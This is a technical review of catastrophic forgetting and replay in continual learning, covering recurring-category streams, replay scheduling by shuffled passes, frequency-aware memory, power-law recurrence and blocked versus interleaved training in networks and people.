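Each factor's numerator cancels the denominator of the next, which leaves *C*/*N*, so the mean gap is *N*/*C* phases. With two categories per phase, that is 5 phases for a dataset of ten categories and 50 for a dataset of a hundred. A given pair from the hundred appears together once in 4,950 phases on average, so a category nearly always returns paired with a different one.

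A small network trained on handwritten digits seemed at first to learn nothing lasting, and its accuracy depended only on the current phase. As the phases continued, its accuracy climbed quickly and dropped less on absent categories. Most versions of the training program reached the accuracy of shuffled training.

The most reliable version changed the usual training method by removing momentum, which carries gradients from the previous phase into the current one, and masking the absent categories so that training could not lower their scores. Across three datasets of small greyscale images, it accumulated knowledge at every learning rate that Lesort and colleagues tried. Versions with momentum and no mask could also accumulate knowledge, but they were more sensitive to the settings.

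In a second experiment from the same paper, the network forgot much more at a similar gap. It learned to tell apart five CIFAR-100 categories, then trained on other tasks, each with five other categories with scrambled pixels. Even when the original task returned after every five tasks, accuracy on it collapsed completely between returns. A single pass of retraining still showed relearning savings, so some of the earlier learning remained. In the digit experiments, a fixed cycle of five pairs returned each pair every fifth phase, but accuracy built up over the cycles. The intervening material probably explains much of the difference, because scrambled images share little useful structure with real ones, while pairs of digits share a lot with each other.

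Hemati and colleagues built a second generator for long streams like these, in which some categories can return more often than others. Its settings are the number of phases, the number of images per phase, a distribution for first appearances, and a return probability for each category. The generator draws each category's first phase from the distribution, then uses the return probability to decide at random whether the category appears in each later phase. It divides each phase's images equally among the categories present and samples them from the dataset, so previously seen images can appear again. Each return adds training, unlike in the slot-based generator.

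The main long stream had 500 phases drawn from an image dataset, and every category had a 0.2 probability of returning in each phase. The mean gap between appearances was therefore five phases, but about 11% of gaps were longer than ten. Most categories first appeared in the first quarter of the stream, and by the end the average category had returned about 80 times. Replay's lead over plain training shrank from around 25 percentage points at phase 100 to 7 at phase 500, because replay levelled off while plain training kept improving. Early in the stream, accuracy on a single category dropped to zero whenever that category was absent, but later absences reduced accuracy much less.

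The return probability and the mean gap stayed constant throughout, so the improvement between phases 100 and 500 came from the growing number of returns and the extra training that came with them. When the researchers varied the return probability, frequency and gap changed together, and plain training gained far more from frequent returns than replay did. This is expected, since replay already keeps every category's gap short, however rarely the category returns in the stream.

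The objection about extra data is harder to dismiss here, because a 500-phase stream contains much more training than a 100-phase one. But the network could not have benefited from the extra training if each phase had erased what it learned in earlier phases.

### How the network settles

To find out why absences became less harmful, Hemati and colleagues took the network's weights from two points in the stream, ten phases apart, and built a series of networks with weights on the straight line between them. Early in the stream, accuracy on data from the first point fell sharply along this line. Towards the end it fell only slightly, so the network could move from one set of weights to the other with little loss of accuracy on that data.

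They also measured how far each part of the network had moved from its starting weights. The earlier layers changed a lot during the first phases and then hardly at all, while the later layers kept moving at a steady rate for the whole stream. Yet a third measurement, which compares the activity patterns of two versions of the network, showed that the network's internal representations changed less and less, especially in the final layers.

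The weights keep moving while the representations settle, which suggests that the later updates mostly follow directions that do little harm. The linear model is loosely similar, since every update brings its weights closer to a shared solution. But its updates have to shrink, whereas those to the later layers of this network showed no sign of getting smaller.

### Categories that return rarely

A model accumulates knowledge of a category slowly when that category seldom returns. In the unbalanced streams used by Hemati and colleagues, frequent categories appeared in every phase, while rare ones had a mean gap of ten phases. Replay can help with the rare categories, but its effect depends on which images are stored.

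A common method, reservoir sampling, keeps a random sample of the whole stream. The memory then has the same imbalance as the stream. With 2,000 stored images, 90 frequent categories and 10 rare ones, it would hold about 22 images of each frequent category and two of each rare one. Equal quotas would give every category 20. Hemati and colleagues went further with frequency-aware replay, which works in three steps:

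1. It counts the phases in which each category has appeared.
2. It gives categories with low counts a larger share of the memory.
3. If a rare category has too few images to fill its share, it gives the free space to more frequent categories.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, where the categories absent from the last phase are all rare ones.

| Stored images | 10% of categories rare: absent categories | 10% rare: all categories | 50% of categories rare: absent categories | 50% rare: all categories |
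|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the stream | 11.4% | 57.7% | 20.5% | 45.6% |
| Equal quotas | 30.9% | 59.5% | 35.7% | 52.0% |
| Frequency-aware | 52.2% | 60.8% | 40.9% | 54.2% |

When few categories were rare, frequency-aware replay raised accuracy on the absent ones to ten times that of plain training and hardly changed the overall average. Adding Caccia and colleagues' masked loss raised accuracy on the absent categories further, to 75.3%, while the overall average stayed at 60.7%. Rare categories then did better than the typical frequent category, so the method may overcompensate. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% rare categories, accuracy on the absent ones was 22.0% with frequency-aware replay and 2.0% with plain training, but the overall average was slightly lower with replay, at 33.0% against 33.5%.

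The rare categories differed from the frequent ones in how often they appeared, the gap between appearances, and how long before the test they last appeared. Any of these differences could explain their poor accuracy under plain training.

### Returns that fade

Anderson and Schooler (1991) found that in newspaper headlines, parents' speech to children and email, the probability of needing a particular memory falls as a power of the time since its last use. Gandhi, Shah and colleagues built image streams in which categories return in a similar pattern (*Natural Mitigation of Catastrophic Interference*, 2024).

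They divided CIFAR-100 into ten phases that each introduced ten new categories, with 500 images per category. In later phases, the number of images from the same ten categories was

5,000 / *x*,

where *x* is 1 in the phase that introduces them, 2 in the next phase, and so on. The group therefore supplied 5,000 images at first, then 2,500, then 1,667, and finally 500 in the tenth phase if it had arrived in the first. In an alternative stream, the number fell exponentially, by about 38% per phase. A third method was experience replay, with a fixed number of stored images per old category. All three methods rehearsed the same total number of old images by the end of the stream. The table gives the final accuracy on all categories.

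| Training | CIFAR-100, 10 phases | CIFAR-100, 20 phases | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 phases | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.6% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Exponential decline | 37.3% | 35.9% | 22.2% | 18.3% |
| Experience replay | 39.9% | 38.6% | 24.2% | 20.7% |
| Power-law decline | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Joint training, in one phase | 50.5% | 50.5% | 34.1% | 34.1% |

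Adding distillation raised the power-law stream's accuracy on ten-phase CIFAR-100 to 46.1%. On handwritten digits, experience replay was slightly more accurate, at 96.5% against 95.9%.

These streams avoid the simplest form of the extra-data objection because the returning images were a shrinking selection of those the network had already trained on. The researchers limited every method to 5,000 training steps per phase, so returning images used steps that would otherwise have gone to new categories. This lowered accuracy on the newest categories, which in the last phase of ten-phase CIFAR-100 was 63.6% in the power-law stream and 76.2% with plain training. Accuracy on older categories was 40.6% in the power-law stream and zero with plain training.

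These experiments do not test long gaps, however, because every old category appears in every later phase. The gap is always one phase, and only the number of images varies. Absences within a phase are also short. The tenth phase of the CIFAR-100 stream has about 14,600 images, including 50 from each of the oldest categories. If the program draws batches of 256 at random, each of these categories appears in more than half of the training steps. By contrast, an item can disappear for a long time in the environments that Anderson and Schooler studied. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that natural recurrence includes random spikes and lulls, which their smooth curves leave out.

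The two declining streams rehearse the same number of images but at different times. The exponential stream concentrates its images soon after a category's first phase, leaving about seven images of each of the oldest categories in the tenth phase, compared with 50 in the power-law stream. Its accuracy on older categories was lower, at 34.3% compared with 40.6%, which suggests that a small but lasting supply of images preserves accuracy better than a larger supply that dwindles.

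It is less clear why the power law also beat experience replay. If replay spread its matched total evenly, it would use about 136 images of each old category per phase, which in the tenth phase is more than the power-law stream supplies for most of them. One possible reason is that the power-law stream is more varied. It presents 250 different images of a category in the phase after its introduction, while a fixed memory repeats the same smaller set.

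The power-law stream's advantage over experience replay depends on how many images of old categories return. When Gandhi and colleagues cut the final share of the oldest categories from 10% of their original images to 1%, accuracy in the power-law stream on CIFAR-100 fell from 43.2% to 28.9%. Experience replay, with its total reduced to match, fell from 39.9% to 26.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the order reversed at the 1% level, where experience replay reached 17.1% and the power law 16.1%.

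### Methods that gain from returns

Returning categories can also change which method is best. In a 2023 competition at the computer vision conference CVPR, teams trained models on CIFAR-100 in streams of 50 phases, each with 2,000 images. Teams could not store images but could keep up to 200 other records, such as lists of features. Hemati and colleagues described the results in 2024 and compared three of the leading entries with standard methods, both on the competition's final streams and on a class-incremental stream of 20 phases.

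| Method | Mean accuracy on three streams with returns | Accuracy on a stream without returns |
|---|---|---|
| HAT-CIR (winner) | 62.8% | 24.3% |
| Horde | 41.1% | 3.4% |
| DWGRNet | 40.9% | 7.6% |
| Replay with 2,000 stored images | 21.9% | 25.4% |
| Plain training | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Joint training of one network | 65.1% | 65.1% |

All three entries train separate networks in different phases and then freeze them, so later training cannot damage what the networks have learned. The winner trained two new networks in each phase, 100 in all. To score a category at test time, it averaged the outputs of the networks from the last three phases in which the category had appeared, with more weight on the most recent. Each time a category returns, the ensemble gains networks that have learned to separate it from a different set of categories. Hemati and colleagues suggest that this variety gives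 the ensemble richer features.

Returns helped, but by less than the table suggests, because the streams also differed in other ways. The streams with returns contained 100,000 images in total, counting repeats, while the stream without returns contained 50,000. The number of phases and the mixture of categories in each phase also differed. The winner nearly matched joint training, but it used 100 networks instead of one.

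Plain training did badly even when categories returned, whereas it improved steadily in the 500-phase streams. One of the competition's three final streams had a fixed return probability of 0.05, so the mean gap was 20 phases and each category returned only about twice before the end. This stream was the hardest of the three for every method except replay with the larger memory. The comparison fits the idea that accumulation needs many returns, although low frequency and long gaps again occurred together.

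*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) extended the comparison to 14 methods, including a new version of Horde. Its class-incremental stream starts with 50 categories of CIFAR-100 and adds five more in each of ten phases. The stream in which categories return also starts with 50 categories, using half of their images, and continues for 99 short phases of 2,000 images each. Each category has a 15% chance of appearing in each of these phases, so it returns after about 6.7 phases on average and appears in around 15 of them. The measure is accuracy on the categories seen so far, averaged over the whole stream.

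| Method | Without returns | With returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.2% | 36.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Distillation | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| PASS | 62.1% | 30.2% |
| FeTrIL | 61.4% | 46.5% |
| Horde | 62.9% | 54.4% |
| Replay with 2,000 stored images | 42.7% | 50.4% |

PASS, a leading method on the stream without returns, performed worse than plain training when categories returned. It stores a summary of each category, mainly the average of its features, and uses the summaries in place of missing images. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that the summaries become unreliable when a short phase contains only some of a category's images, and that distillation then carries the errors from one phase to the next. FeTrIL and Horde also use summaries but freeze the layers that compute the features, so errors can't build up in those layers.

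Horde uses frozen feature networks and trains only a shared final layer on every phase. To represent a category *c* that is absent, it transforms the features of a current image from category *y*:

new feature = average for *c* + (feature − average for *y*) / (spread for *y*) × (spread for *c*).

Suppose a feature averages 2 with a spread of 1 in the current category, and 5 with a spread of 2 in the absent one. An image with a value of 3 becomes a stand-in for the absent category with a value of 7. When a category returns, the program can measure its averages and spreads in networks that had never processed it, where it previously had to guess them.

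Tscheschner and colleagues also tested uneven returns by giving each category its own return probability while keeping the mean at about 15%. Most probabilities lay between 8% and 22%, which correspond to mean gaps of about 13 and 4.5 phases. Most methods lost at most about two percentage points of average accuracy. However, frequency and gap varied together in this test, and an average over all categories can hide poor results on the rarest ones, as it did in the streams of Hemati and colleagues.

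Plain training and elastic weight consolidation reached the figures in the table only because the program froze the final-layer weights of absent categories. Without this protection, the performance of both collapsed, as did that of a similar weight-protecting method. Without it, the network also forgot categories roughly in proportion to the retention interval, the time since it had last trained on them. Differences in frequency can't easily explain this pattern, since every category in that stream was equally likely to return. The pattern reflects the retention interval and does not show whether the gaps between earlier presentations mattered.

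## Gap length separated from frequency

In a random stream, categories that appear less often also have longer gaps between appearances, so natural repetition can't show whether low frequency or long gaps cause forgetting. Replay comes closer to separating the two because the designer chooses both how many stored examples the network trains on and when. Two replay schedules can present every category equally often, on average, but with very different gaps.

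### How replay picks its examples

Tamajo and colleagues express what a network minimises during replay as

*α* × (average loss on the stored examples) + (1 − *α*) × (average loss on the new ones),

usually with *α* = ½. The first term stands in for the loss on all the old data, most of which the program no longer has.

A storage rule determines which examples stay in memory, and a retrieval rule picks some of them for each training step. Researchers studying retrieval have mostly looked at which examples are most useful to replay. One well-known rule replays the examples whose loss the next update would raise most. *Beyond Class Marginals* reports that this rule scored 16 points below random choice on CIFAR-100. Its batches of 32 contained 7.4 different categories on average, compared with 21.7 for random choice, so many categories probably went without replay for long stretches.

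### Gaps under independent draws

Suppose the memory holds *C* categories and each training step replays one example from each of *b* categories. The simplest balanced rule picks the *b* categories at random at every step and ignores what it picked before. Each category then appears in a given step with probability *p* = *b*/*C*. Its gap is *g* steps if it misses *g* − 1 steps in a row and appears in the next one, so

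P(gap = *g*) = (1 − *p*)^(*g*−1) × *p*.

This is a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/*p*, or *C*/*b* steps. The probability of a gap longer than *g* steps is (1 − *p*)^*g*, which never reaches zero, so gaps have no maximum length.

With 200 categories and eight replayed per step, *p* is 0.04 and the mean gap is 25 steps. About one gap in seven is longer than 49 steps, and one in sixty is longer than 100. A run of 3,000 steps contains about 24,000 gaps, of which about one should be longer than 247 steps. The longest gap in the simulation described at the start of this report was close to that, at 263 steps. The longest gap grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

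### Gaps under shuffled passes

The alternative in *Beyond Class Marginals*, randomised-pass replay, works like dealing from a shuffled deck that has one card for each stored category.

1. At each step, the program removes from the deck any category that has dropped out of memory and inserts any newly stored category at a random position.
2. It deals *b* categories from the deck.
3. It picks one stored example at random from each of them.
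4. If the deck runs out partway through a step, the program shuffles all the stored categories into a new deck. It moves any that it has already dealt in this step to the end, then continues.
5. The network trains on these examples together with the new data, and the program keeps the rest of the deck for the next step.

The program doesn't need information about which categories will arrive later or where phases begin, and the network trains on no more examples than before.

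With 200 categories and eight per step, each pass through the deck takes 25 steps. A category dealt in step *i* of one pass and step *j* of the next has a gap of 25 − *i* + *j* steps, so the longest possible gap is 49 steps, from the first step of one pass to the last step of the next. The mean gap is still 25 steps, but the standard deviation falls from 24.5 steps under independent draws to 10.2.

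When *b* does not divide *C* exactly, a pass can end partway through a step. The categories that the program moves to the end of the new deck have only just appeared, and they return within ⌈*C*/*b*⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. All the others come before them in the new deck. No gap can therefore exceed

2⌈*C*/*b*⌉ − 1.

For 100 categories and eight per step, this limit is 25 steps, which was also the longest gap in the simulation. A slightly looser limit applies to a category that stays in the memory while others join or leave. If the memory loses a category, no retrieval rule can limit that category's gap.

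The longest gap in any schedule is at least ⌈*C*/*b*⌉ steps. In the example, 24 steps can cover only 192 of the 200 categories, so at least one category has a gap of 25 steps or more. Making every gap exactly 25 steps requires a fixed cycle, in which each category always appears with the same seven others. Shuffled passes allow longer gaps but change which categories appear together in each pass.

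### Effects on accuracy

The main experiments used an 18-layer network that started from random weights and trained on each image once, with 32 new and eight replayed images per step. The memory held a random sample of 5,120 images from the stream. Training used the masked loss of Caccia and colleagues, which leaves absent categories out of the softmax for new images. In the imbalanced streams, the most common category in each phase had 10 or 100 times as many images as the rarest. The table shows final accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

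| Stream | Independent draws | Fixed cycle | Shuffled passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 19.4% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 to 1 | 11.2% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 8.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 to 1 | 7.8% | 8.5% | 9.4% |

Shuffled passes beat independent draws by 0.72 to 1.67 percentage points. Because accuracies were low, the relative gains were larger, between 6% and 22%. When the storage rule gave every category an equal share of the memory, the gains were still 0.58 to 1.77 points, so they did not depend on an uneven memory. In the imbalanced streams where the researchers examined individual categories, average forgetting fell by 1.7 to 2.8 points.

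They also tested a vision transformer, an image network of a different design, pretrained on millions of photographs. It kept 500 images in memory. The 99th percentile in the table is the length that only one gap in a hundred exceeds under independent draws. Each change is the accuracy with shuffled passes minus the accuracy with independent draws, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Replayed per step | 99th-percentile gap, 10-to-1 stream | Change in accuracy | 99th-percentile gap, balanced stream | Change in accuracy |
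|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 34.2 steps | +2.08 | 37.6 steps | +0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 8.0 steps | −0.14 | 9.0 steps | −1.09 |
| ImageNet-R | 8 | 61.4 steps | +1.53 | 63.9 steps | +0.85 |
| ImageNet-R | 32 | 15.6 steps | +0.17 | 15.8 steps | +0.22 |

Only the two gains on imbalanced streams with eight replayed images and the loss on balanced CIFAR-100 with 32 replayed images are statistically distinguishable from zero. Increasing the memory to 5,120 images raised those gains to 3.51 and 2.36 points.

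The lack of a gain with 32 replayed images is consistent with long gaps causing the forgetting, because larger replay batches leave few long gaps to remove. The balanced streams fit this explanation less well. With eight replayed images, their gaps were as long as those in the imbalanced streams, but their gains were smaller and uncertain. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that something besides gap length matters.

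### Is gap length the cause?

Long gaps don't fully explain the differences in accuracy between schedules. On CIFAR-100 with 10-to-1 imbalance, the longest gap in a run averaged 81 steps for independent draws, 24 for shuffled passes and 13 for the fixed cycle, while the mean gaps were all between 6.6 and 6.8 steps. Yet shuffled passes had a higher accuracy than the fixed cycle in every stream, and on balanced CIFAR-100 the fixed cycle did worse than independent draws.

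The researchers then varied how often the program reshuffled the deck, using each order four times before reshuffling in one schedule and sixteen times in another. These tests used 10-to-1 streams and an ordinary linear final layer instead of the main experiments' bias-free classifier. Gains are again relative to independent draws.

| Schedule | CIFAR-100: pairs of categories that ever share a batch | CIFAR-100: gain | Tiny-ImageNet: pairs that ever share a batch | Tiny-ImageNet: gain |
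|---|---|---|---|---|
| New order every pass | 74% | +1.23 | 57% | +1.16 |
| New order every 4 passes | 60% | +1.15 | 43% | +1.20 |
| New order every 16 passes | 52% | +1.04 | 36% | +1.23 |
| Fixed cycle | 17% | +0.47 | 7% | +0.84 |

The variety of companions doesn't fully explain the results either. On Tiny-ImageNet, the schedules that reused an order did only marginally better than the one that always reshuffled. One reading is that a category benefits from both regular returns and some variety in its companions, and that the fixed cycle provides only the regular returns. In the linear model, too, a fixed cycle can cause more forgetting than a random order.

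Shuffled passes also change how often individual categories are replayed and the retention interval, both of which affect accuracy. In the 200-category example, they replay every category exactly 120 times in 3,000 steps. Independent draws average 120 replays with a standard deviation of about 11, so about six categories would get fewer than 100. When training stops, a category has gone an average of 24 steps without replay under independent draws, but only 12 under shuffled passes if training stops at the end of a pass. Even a schedule designed to hold frequency fixed therefore changes it for individual categories, and some of the gain may come from a more recent last replay. The fixed cycle has both advantages too, so they can't explain why shuffled passes beat it.

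A cleaner test than any of the controls would put the 200 categories into 25 permanent groups of eight and change only the order in which the groups return, either in rotation or with some long absences. Each category would always appear with the same seven others, and the designer could equalise the number of replays and the final retention interval.

The masked loss complicates the explanation further, because most of the gain from shuffled passes disappeared without it. Shuffled passes gained 1.23 points on CIFAR-100 with the mask and 0.30 without it, and 1.16 and 0.09 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Neither gain without the mask was distinguishable from zero. A second replay method, which also trains the network to reproduce its stored outputs, gained about 1 point from shuffling with the mask and at most 0.24 without it.

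The researchers propose that gap length matters because a category's bias falls while the category is absent. The mask slows that fall, so removing the mask should have made long gaps more harmful and shuffled passes more useful, but the opposite happened. Perhaps the pressure from 32 new images at every step is so strong that the timing of eight replayed ones hardly matters. The bias can't explain the main results, because the classifier in those experiments had no bias terms.

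The accuracy gain from shuffled passes also depends on memory size. With 200 stored images on the 10-to-1 CIFAR-100 stream, shuffled passes halved the 99th-percentile gap but raised accuracy by only 0.30 points, and categories disappeared from memory about 16 times per run. With 5,120 stored images, no categories disappeared and accuracy rose by 1.23 points.

The fixed cycle comes from work with a much larger system. Hickok and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Watch Your Step*, trained a pretrained object detector on 15 new datasets in turn, with one replayed image for each new one. Its mean average precision on the original categories, a measure of how well it finds and labels objects, was 24.2 before the new training and 0.0 afterwards without replay. The score after training was 21.8 with random replay, 22.2 when replay cycled through the categories in a fixed order, and 22.5 with the best of the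 more elaborate retrieval rules. The choice among these replay methods therefore changed the score by less than a point, compared with a gain of more than 20 points from using any of them.

They also tried using less replay when the new images were already easy for the detector. Skipping replay for 3% of new images lowered the score from 21.8 to 20.9, and skipping it for 15% lowered the score to 18.7.

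### Choosing the phase in which to replay

Klasson, Kjellström and Zhang (2022), in *Learn the Time to Learn*, consider a system that can store all its old data but has little time to train on it. In their simplest experiment, a network learned the ten digits two at a time and could replay ten images of 0 and 1 during only one of the later phases. Average accuracy at the end was highest when the replay came in the last phase. Replay frequency was the same in every run, but later replay meant a longer gap before 0 and 1 reappeared and a shorter retention interval afterward, so the retention interval seems to have mattered more than the gap.

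They then used a tree search to look for good schedules, which specify how a small replay memory is shared among the earlier phases whenever a new phase begins. The search trains the network many times under different schedules and concentrates on the most promising ones. On the digits, with ten replayed images per phase, the best schedule reached 97.9%, compared with 94.0% for equal shares. The network was told at test time which pair each image belonged to. On CIFAR-100, the search found irregular schedules, some of which replayed an early phase steadily at first and at varying intervals later.

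These schedules change how often each phase returns as well as when, so they don't isolate timing. The search also needs many complete runs through the stream, which a real incremental learner can't make. To replace the search, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses what to replay based on the network's current accuracy on each phase. The policy was competitive with simpler rules when the phases arrived in new orders.

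### Early or late within a phase

Several recent studies of language models fix the amount of replay and vary when it happens within a phase. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures time by how far the weights have moved, because early training steps in a phase change the model more than later ones. One "day" is the total movement over the first 24 steps. The method replays old examples after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days, and so on, a schedule borrowed from studies of human memory. After 15 language tasks, the average score was 42.5 with these lengthening intervals, 40.9 with equal intervals and 37.2 with shrinking ones.

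This is not clear evidence for gradually longer gaps, because the schedule restarts with every new task. An old example is replayed often at the start of each task, so its gaps don't lengthen over its lifetime. The schedule mainly concentrates replay when the weights change fastest. That probably helps because, as De Lange and colleagues argued in explaining the stability gap, the first steps on new material cause much of the damage. However, replaying only after each task had finished scored 40.9, well above the shrinking intervals, so late replay isn't always the worst choice. The comparison used one order of tasks and the smallest of the four models.

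Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, controlled the replayed material more tightly. They trained two language models, Mistral and Qwen, with seven billion parameters each, on a new labelling task and replayed the same 228 old examples in the same order, either spread evenly, mostly early or mostly late. Mistral kept 98.4% of its old answers with even replay and 97.8% with late replay, a difference of one answer in 184 across the eight runs. Qwen kept all of its old answers under every schedule. Without replay, Mistral kept 5%.

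The timing of replay did affect the loss on old material during training. With late replay, this loss rose above its starting level before coming down again, but with even or early replay it did not exceed that level at any recorded point. The temporary rise would harm a system that people use while it is still learning, even if the final score were the same.

Replay can also come after the new material is finished. In *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a linear model to compare mixing stored examples with the new data against finishing the new task and then revisiting the old tasks one at a time. They proved that revisiting afterwards leads to less forgetting when the tasks are dissimilar enough, because mixed training then has to fit conflicting examples at once. In deep networks, a hybrid that mixed in examples from similar tasks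 and revisited dissimilar tasks afterwards did better than mixing everything.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a small advantage for replay during training over a single recovery stage at the end. A language model trained on five domains in turn scored 50.8 with a fixed amount of replay for each earlier domain at every stage, and 49.9 with the recovery stage. The recovery version used fewer training steps, but training it for the same number did not raise its score.

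Other schedules change the amount of replay as well as its timing. *Task-Focused Consolidation with Spaced Recall* (2025) describes a method that replays only in selected passes through the data. It reached 10.2% accuracy, compared with 7.4% for standard replay, while using 77% fewer replay batches. The same method reached 13.2% when it replayed continuously, so reducing replay lowered its accuracy.

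### Longer gaps between repeats of an image

Most of these results favour avoiding long absences, but *Do Your Best and Get Enough Rest for Continual Learning* (Kang, Seifer and colleagues, 2025) lengthened gaps on purpose and found a benefit. A network usually makes several passes through the data of a phase and sees each image once per pass. Kang, Seifer and colleagues put several altered copies of an image into the same batch and cut the number of passes by the same factor. The network trained on as many images in total, but the gap between returns of the same image was longer.

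Networks forgot more of an image during the longer intervals, but after the phase ended, accuracy declined most slowly for the network whose intervals were three times the usual length. On CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, adding the full method to ordinary replay raised final accuracy from 50.3% to 52.6%, and adding it to a method that classifies by the nearest average of stored examples raised final accuracy from 64.1% to 69.7%. The full method also trains the network to give similar predictions for all the copies of an image, so the longer interval may not account for all of the gain.

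These intervals separate repeats of one image, while other images of the same category continue to appear, so the result doesn't conflict with the advantage of short gaps between presentations of a category. In Hickok and Kudithipudi's detector, forbidding the program to replay the same image twice within one of the new datasets raised the score on the original categories from 21.8 to 22.1. A stricter rule that allowed no repeats until the program had replayed a third of the memory lowered it to 21.6. These differences are small, but they also suggest that the best interval for a single image is neither the shortest nor the longest.

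Some methods build lengthening intervals into the schedule from the start. *MSSR* (2026) assigns each stored example a memory strength that grows with every replay, and estimates the time until retention falls to a threshold *θ* as

strength / rate of forgetting × ln(1/*θ*).

With a strength of 100, a rate of 1 and a threshold of 0.9, an example is due for replay after about 10.5 steps. Doubling the strength lengthens the interval to about 21 steps. The intervals lengthen because the formula assumes that each replay makes the memory more durable. The formula can't show whether replay has this effect in a neural network, apart from the extra training it supplies.

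## Blocked and interleaved training

The replay schedules in the previous section all kept old material in the training stream and varied how regularly it came back. Blocked training removes old material until the learner has finished with something else, and an ordinary network usually forgets it in the meantime. People, however, sometimes learn two rules better in separate blocks than mixed together.

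### What changes with the order

Going from AAAABBBB to ABABABAB changes the gaps, the retention intervals and the juxtaposition of categories (how often an example of one category directly follows an example of another). Psychologists often use a milder contrast. Carvalho and Goldstone (2013), in *Putting category learning in order*, taught students three categories at a time. The category changed from one trial to the next 25% of the time in the blocked order and 75% in the interleaved order. With pure blocks, students would always have known the answer and could have stopped paying attention.

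The figures below follow from these percentages if each of the other two categories is equally likely after a change. A gap of 1 means that a category appears on two consecutive trials.

| | Blocked (25% changes) | Interleaved (75% changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 3 trials | 3 trials |
| Share of gaps that are 1 trial long | 75% | 25% |
| Mean length of the other gaps | 9 trials | 3.7 trials |
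| Neighbouring trials with different categories | 25% | 75% |
| Mean retention interval when training ends | 5.3 trials | 1.8 trials |

The mean gap is the same in both orders because each category fills a third of the trials. Interleaving makes the gaps more even and shortens the retention interval by a few trials, or less than half a minute, but the largest change is in the juxtaposition of categories.

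Strict blocking of two long tasks changes the retention interval far more, since the second block may last thousands of trials.

### Two rules for the same images

In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) compared blocked and interleaved training in a small network. Each input image showed a blurred spot at one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. The network had to accept or reject the image based on the spot's horizontal position in the first task and its vertical position in the second. Both tasks used the same 25 images, so only two extra input units, one switched on for each task, indicated which rule applied.

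The network had 100 hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its summed input is negative, and a single output unit. It trained on 10,000 trials, half from each task. It reached 100% accuracy on both tasks when they were interleaved, but when they were presented in blocks, it learned the first and then forgot it while learning the second.

The researchers plotted the network's answer for every spot position. After blocked training, it applied the second task's rule to both tasks, dividing the images by vertical position regardless of the task signal. Such a network gets the first task right only where the two rules agree, which is half of the images that gain or lose a reward, the same as guessing.

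The two solutions differed in how the hidden layer represented the images. Each image produces 100 activations, which define a point in 100-dimensional space, and the researchers compressed these points into three dimensions to examine their arrangement. After interleaved training, the points formed two lines at right angles. Points on one line differed by horizontal position and those on the other by vertical position, so the network kept only the information each task needed. The task signal separated the two lines along the third dimension. After blocked training, the points for the two tasks lay parallel to each other, in the arrangement that suited the second task.

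Interleaved training produced this separation through the weights from the task units. Many hidden units developed a positive weight from one task unit and a negative weight from the other, so they were active in one task and inactive in the other, a pattern called context gating. About a fifth of the hidden units came to respond to the relevant position in only one task, whereas blocked training produced no such units. Within a block, the task signal never changes, so the network can learn the current rule without it.

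### People learn the rules better in blocks

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had already given people a version of this problem. On each trial, participants saw pictures of a garden and then a tree, and decided whether to plant the tree there. In the north garden the reward depended on how many leaves the tree had, and in the south garden it depended on how many branches. Participants had to discover both rules by trial and error. Some practised one garden at a time and others both in random order. Everyone then took a test without feedback, in which the two gardens were randomly mixed.

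Blocked training led to better test performance. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, call this surprising because the test involved many switches between gardens, which should have favoured the interleaved group. That group had practised switching throughout training, while the blocked group had switched only once.

When Flesch, Nagy and colleagues reanalysed the data, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.022), at roughly half a standard deviation. Both groups made careless errors about equally often, but the interleaved group placed the boundary between good and bad trees less accurately. The interleaved group also did worse on trees that required different answers in the two gardens. They seem to have partly merged the two rules into one, such as planting any tree with a lot of leaves and branches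 combined.

Merging the two rules is a reasonable shortcut for someone who loses track of which garden they are in. On a five-by-five grid of trees, with neutral trees excluded and ties guessed, the combined rule is right 80% of the time in each garden. Using one garden's rule in both is right 100% of the time in that garden and 50% in the other, an average of 75%.

*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (2024) reports a similar result with short stories. People read 200 stories one sentence at a time and repeatedly chose which of two events would come next. Each story opened in either the "Jungle Brew House" or the "Deep Ocean Cafe", and the order of the later events, which were the same for both, depended on the location. Nobody told the readers that the location mattered. Those who read one kind of story at a time learned the two patterns better, and blocks early in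 training helped most. A second, independent sample gave the same result. In simulations, however, standard networks came close to perfect with interleaved stories and showed interference with blocked ones.

### A lingering task signal and gated units

Why would mixing the tasks hurt people? Flesch, Nagy and colleagues suggest that the brain's record of the current task lags behind events. They modelled the lag by replacing the network's task signal with a running average:

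signal now = (1 − *α*) × true signal + *α* × previous signal.

If *α* is 0.8 and the task changes after a long block, the signal on the first trial of the new task is still 80% for the old task. The new task has the larger share only from the fourth trial on. Blocked training has only one task change in thousands of trials, so this lag hardly matters. If the tasks are interleaved at random, the current task's share of the signal averages only 60%, and on some trials the other task has the larger share.

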